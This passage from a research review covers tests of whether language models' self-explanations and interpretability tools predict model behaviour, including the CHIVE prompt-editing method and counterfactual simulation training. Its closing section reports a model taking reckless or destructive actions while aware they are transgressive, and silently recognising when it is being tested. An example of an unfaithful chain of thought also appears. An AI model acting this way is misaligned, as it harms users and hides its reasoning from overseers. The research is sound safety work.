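$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*}\mathbf{1}\bigl[h_e(x') = o_{x'}\bigr]$$

Here $C^*$ is the set of altered questions for which the explanation implies an answer, $h_e(x')$ is the answer a reader infers, and $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual answer. If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 83%. *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between the questions in $C^*$. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it implies answers to more varied questions.

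Language models wrote the altered questions, and human annotators judged what each explanation implied. Some of these judgements depended on outside knowledge. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, but only to a reader who knows that pigs are omnivores. A model that has not learned this fact could answer "no" for pigs without contradicting its explanation. Chen and colleagues told the annotators to use human knowledge, so a fact the model has not learned can count against a faithful explanation.

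On yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84%. Chains of thought were not clearly more precise than explanations written after the answer. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations, with a correlation of 0.012. Different annotators' plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so noise in the ratings can't account for the near-zero correlation.

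An explanation may contribute little to a precision of 80%, because someone who sees only the original question and answer might predict the model's answer in the altered case just as well. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore scores an explanation only by how much it improves on a prediction made without it. This score still doesn't show whether the explanation or the model is at fault. When GPT-4 contradicts its explanation about pork, the explanation may be false, or GPT-4 may answer the same question differently each time.

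### Finding causes by editing the prompt

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, deal with this by asking many times. Their automated procedure, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a language model's answers to mostly real user prompts and runs experiments to find the cause. Earlier tests had typically planted a hint in the prompt, so the experimenters knew in advance which cause to look for. CHIVE has four steps:

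1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. **Screen.** A second language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out an unexpected behaviour. It writes a yes/no question that determines whether an answer shows the behaviour, and this question stays the same from then on.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt to test possible causes, typically 10 to 15 times. After each edit the model answers another 30 times, and a classifier counts how many answers show the behaviour.
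4. **Verify.** A language model judges how well the experiments support the proposed cause, on a scale from 1 to 10. Investigations that score at least 8 go into the evaluation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down, and adds `min`. So `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. The agent's edits had these effects:

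| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Parameters renamed `a` and `b` | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Parameters renamed `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
| Parameters renamed `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Only `max` renamed | 17% |
| Only `min` renamed | 7% |
| Comment added on what the parameters do | 73% |
| Rest of the program removed | 93% |

The names don't affect what the function computes, so the model is erratic, and an explanation that attributes its errors to the names correctly makes it look erratic. The experiments also make the explanation more precise by showing that the combination of names caused the problem, since either name alone caused few errors.

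Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, because the agent's written explanation may be partly wrong or leave out a cause. They take up to four claims from each investigation. Each claim states that a particular edit changes the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and they discard edits with effects in between. The false claims are hard to spot because the agent thought each edit was worth testing. For instance, removing the rest of the program seemed a reasonable idea but changed the error rate by only about 7 points.

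### Stable causes and unstable behaviour

With too few answers, an edit that has no effect can seem to matter. Suppose a model makes an error half the time at random, with or without the edit. With one answer before the edit and one after, the two will differ half the time. With ten answers before and ten after, the error rate will still change by 50 percentage points or more by chance in about one in 24 trials. With 30 before and 30 after, this will happen in about one in 7,000.

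The agent tries several edits per behaviour, which makes it more likely that at least one gives a misleading result by chance. This hardly matters with 30 answers, but CHIVE uses only ten for training data. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which reuses the procedure on the newer model Qwen3.6-27B, also uses ten. Some labels in the training data are therefore probably wrong.

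Repeated sampling can't establish that a reliable effect has an intelligible cause. Karvonen and colleagues mention stories whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after minor changes in the prompt. The model might use Anna in all 30 answers to one wording and Sarah in all 30 answers to another. The effect of that edit is large and repeatable, but nobody could have predicted it from an account of how the model works. To remove such cases, the researchers filtered the claims. For Gemma, the filters had these effects:

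| Filter | Claims left |
|---|---|
| None | 4,433 |
| The cause is concrete, and true and false claims are equally numerous | 1,637 |
| A new version of the same edit has the same effect | 1,433 |
| The edit changes only one thing | 1,294 |

Only 29% of the claims remain, though some were removed to balance true and false ones. The screening step had already excluded behaviour that appears in fewer than 30% of answers. If a behaviour appears in 40% of answers, even an edit that eliminates it changes its rate by only 40 points, short of the 50 needed for a true claim.

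The filters make the labels more trustworthy but narrow the test. A model that responds to trivial changes of wording is a problem for its users, and an auditor would want to know whether an explainer reveals this behaviour. The filtered claims mostly concern frequent behaviour with a cause that someone can name, so they provide little evidence on that question.

### Three tools that read activations

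Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder and sparse autoencoders. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim about it, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition, it had only the conversation and the claim. In the others, it could also use one of the tools up to five times, for example to get descriptions of the activations at 32 tokens it chose. It could not edit the prompt or the activations, because it would then have been running the experiment instead of predicting the result.

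The main measure was *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results on the 1,294 Gemma claims, including repeat runs with two other predictors.

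| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. With Opus, Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and tokens per call. The changes in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and for the unfiltered claims. Another model, Claude Fable 5, spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, but this didn't help either. Several of the researchers had helped develop activation oracles and the natural language autoencoder, so they had no obvious interest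 in finding no benefit.

The same kinds of tools had helped investigators find some implanted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the cause lies. A model trained to conceal a secret word may have that word in its activations even when the conversation doesn't mention it, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. In the `randomNum` case, the cause is two words visible in the prompt. A description of Gemma's activations that mentions minimums, maximums and ranges adds little, because the predictor needs to know whether the names *caused* the error.

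The tools almost never supplied that link. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal relationship for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information. But adding them to the predictor's own estimate raised AUROC by only 0.001, presumably because the conversation already contained the same clues.

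The autoencoder changed some predictions, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect". With it, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. On a test with four false claims for every true one, the same figures would have made the autoencoder look useful, because overall accuracy would have risen from about 74% to 77%.

The tools' output may not have been false. In one conversation, Gemma had to look up a Twitch streamer's goals, but the user hadn't named a streamer. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. But xqc is a famous streamer, so the descriptions may have been accurate about what Gemma's activations contained, and the predictor may have inferred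 too much from them.

The test doesn't show how much improvement was possible, since it may be impossible to predict what some edits do without trying them. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations lack the causal information or current tools fail to extract it.

The tools might still be useful for suggesting causes that other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which researchers had used a natural language autoencoder to suggest why a model misbehaved or how it planned a rhyme. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. Each model named the right cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This gives some reason to doubt that the tool was needed, but the evidence is limited because there were only four cases and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers.

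### What models' own explanations add

The most favourable evidence on self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 language models classify cases from seven datasets, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted how each of the 18 would classify a similar case, with and without the explanation. The 7,000 pairs of cases differed in at most two features. Both cases in each pair came from the datasets, which avoided the incoherent cases that artificial edits can produce.

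Because predictors who are already accurate have little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

The *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG) measures how much of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy an explanation produces. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, that is 9 of a possible 30 points, so the NSG is 30%. Explanations helped for all 18 models, raising accuracy by 4 to 11 points, with NSGs from 11% to 37%.

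For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer, a failure that the averages don't show. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

A model that answers inconsistently would produce such failures even if its explanations were good. To measure this, Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal predictor who always knew the model's most frequent answer:

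| Model | NSG achieved | Highest NSG possible | Lost to the model's randomness | Remaining shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 22.2 points | 42.2 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | 9.0 points | 56.1 points |

Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's distance from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's. The rest may come from the explanations or from predictors misreading them.

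It is less clear that the explanations help because the models have self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Averaged by family, the NSG started at between 30% and 36% and fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. The drop was consistent across all five families, and they regard it as evidence of self-knowledge. But around nine tenths of the benefit remained, so much of it may come from spelling out reasoning that most capable models share.

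In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to change a case so that they would have classified it differently, then ran each model on its altered case in a new conversation. When the task was to predict income from age and education, the changes reversed the classification 97% of the time on average. But they were usually much larger than necessary. Asked to turn a cheap house into one worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest permitted value for every feature in 46% of cases. Readers learn little from such an answer about how large a change was needed. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the success rate on the income task fell to 36%.

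To check whether the models' answers were too unstable for any such explanation to hold, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B repeat the income predictions under 50 rewordings of the prompt. Of the changes that had failed originally, 91.4% failed under every rewording. The model's behaviour was consistent, so the fault lies fairly clearly with its explanations of that behaviour.

The two studies by Mayne and his co-authors are compatible. A model can correctly identify a patient's age as a factor in its answer, which helps someone predict its answer for a much older patient, even if it can't identify the age at which its answer would change. The later study also used newer models, which might do better on the earlier task.

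A model can give a plausible reason for its answer that isn't the real one. Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B with its chain of thought switched on. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14, the model always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its chain of thought cited the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in 4 of 30 answers instead of all 30.

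### Training models to explain themselves

If models explain themselves badly, training might help. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models when their chains of thought let another model predict their answers to altered prompts. In one setting, the original prompt contained a cue, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and the altered prompt left it out. In the other, a language model wrote related questions, and the researchers kept those on which the predictor and the trained model disagreed about the correct answer.

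Training improved detection of the cues' influence by about 35 points, on a measure that rewards catching real influence and penalises false alarms. On the more general questions, accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets that gain came entirely from answers becoming easier to predict, not from the chain of thought. Training in one setting didn't carry over to the other, so a model that has learned to report the influence of planted cues has not necessarily learned to explain itself in general.

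Karvonen and colleagues hoped CHIVE's more varied data would give broader results. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to answer "why did you do that?" with the findings of CHIVE's investigations, and gave the models' explanations to five predictors of different strengths. The explanations the models gave before training didn't help any of the predictors, while those they gave after training helped the weakest predictors and made the strongest ones less accurate.

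Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to explanations that were confident, specific and often wrong. A strong predictor can already infer a good deal from the conversation, so believing these explanations can do more harm to its predictions. This is a problem for any test of this kind, because uplift depends on which predictor receives the explanation. A developer who had used only a weak predictor would have concluded that the training worked.

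A test with planted opinions shows that the smaller model had learned to mention the user's opinion, but not to distinguish when it mattered. Before training, the model almost never attributed its answer to the opinion. Afterwards it did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer, and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't.

Training the same models to answer only "yes" or "no" to claims about particular edits worked better. On new conversations, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations. They did slightly better than Opus on the unfiltered claims. On claims that the filter had rejected because the cause was too vague, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.848 and Opus scored 0.822. Much of this behaviour was therefore predictable.

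This success doesn't require self-knowledge either. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Likewise, Qwen trained on data about Llama predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did.

### When nobody can check the answer

All these tests measure how well a tool predicts what an edit does, but nobody needs such a tool, because anyone who can run the model can find out directly. Developers want explanations for cases where they can't run such an experiment, and they already use interpretability tools in those cases.

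Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The card also reports that the model often recognises that it is being tested and doesn't always write this down. Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview has sections on measuring such unstated awareness and on inhibiting the model's internal representations of it. *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic's post about the tool of that name, also links the tool to safety testing before a model's release.

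Karvonen and colleagues accept that their test is only a proxy for such uses. They argue that this is largely unavoidable, since a test needs answers that someone can check. If a tool improves predictions where the answer is known, we have more reason to trust it where the answer is unknown, and if it doesn't improve them, that is a bad sign for its other uses. They add that system cards mostly present these findings with caveats about how far to trust the tools.

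CHIVE's null result counts directly against relying on a tool's description to support a causal claim, such as "the model behaved well *because* it recognised a test", because the descriptions almost always covered both the edited feature and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. CHIVE doesn't examine whether the tools are right about what the activations contain, as in the claim "the model represents this situation as a test". Inhibiting that representation and observing whether the behaviour changes is better evidence for the causal claim, although the intervention may also disturb other things in the model. CHIVE excluded such interventions, so its result doesn't count against them.

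The proxy may also be too pessimistic. A model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested is in its activations but not in the text. In that respect it is more like an implanted secret, which these tools have sometimes found, than like the parameter names in `randomNum`. A closer proxy would use natural behaviour whose cause is missing from the conversation but recorded elsewhere. In one of the four published autoencoder cases, for example, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt, and the tool pointed to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. A developer can check the training data for such examples.
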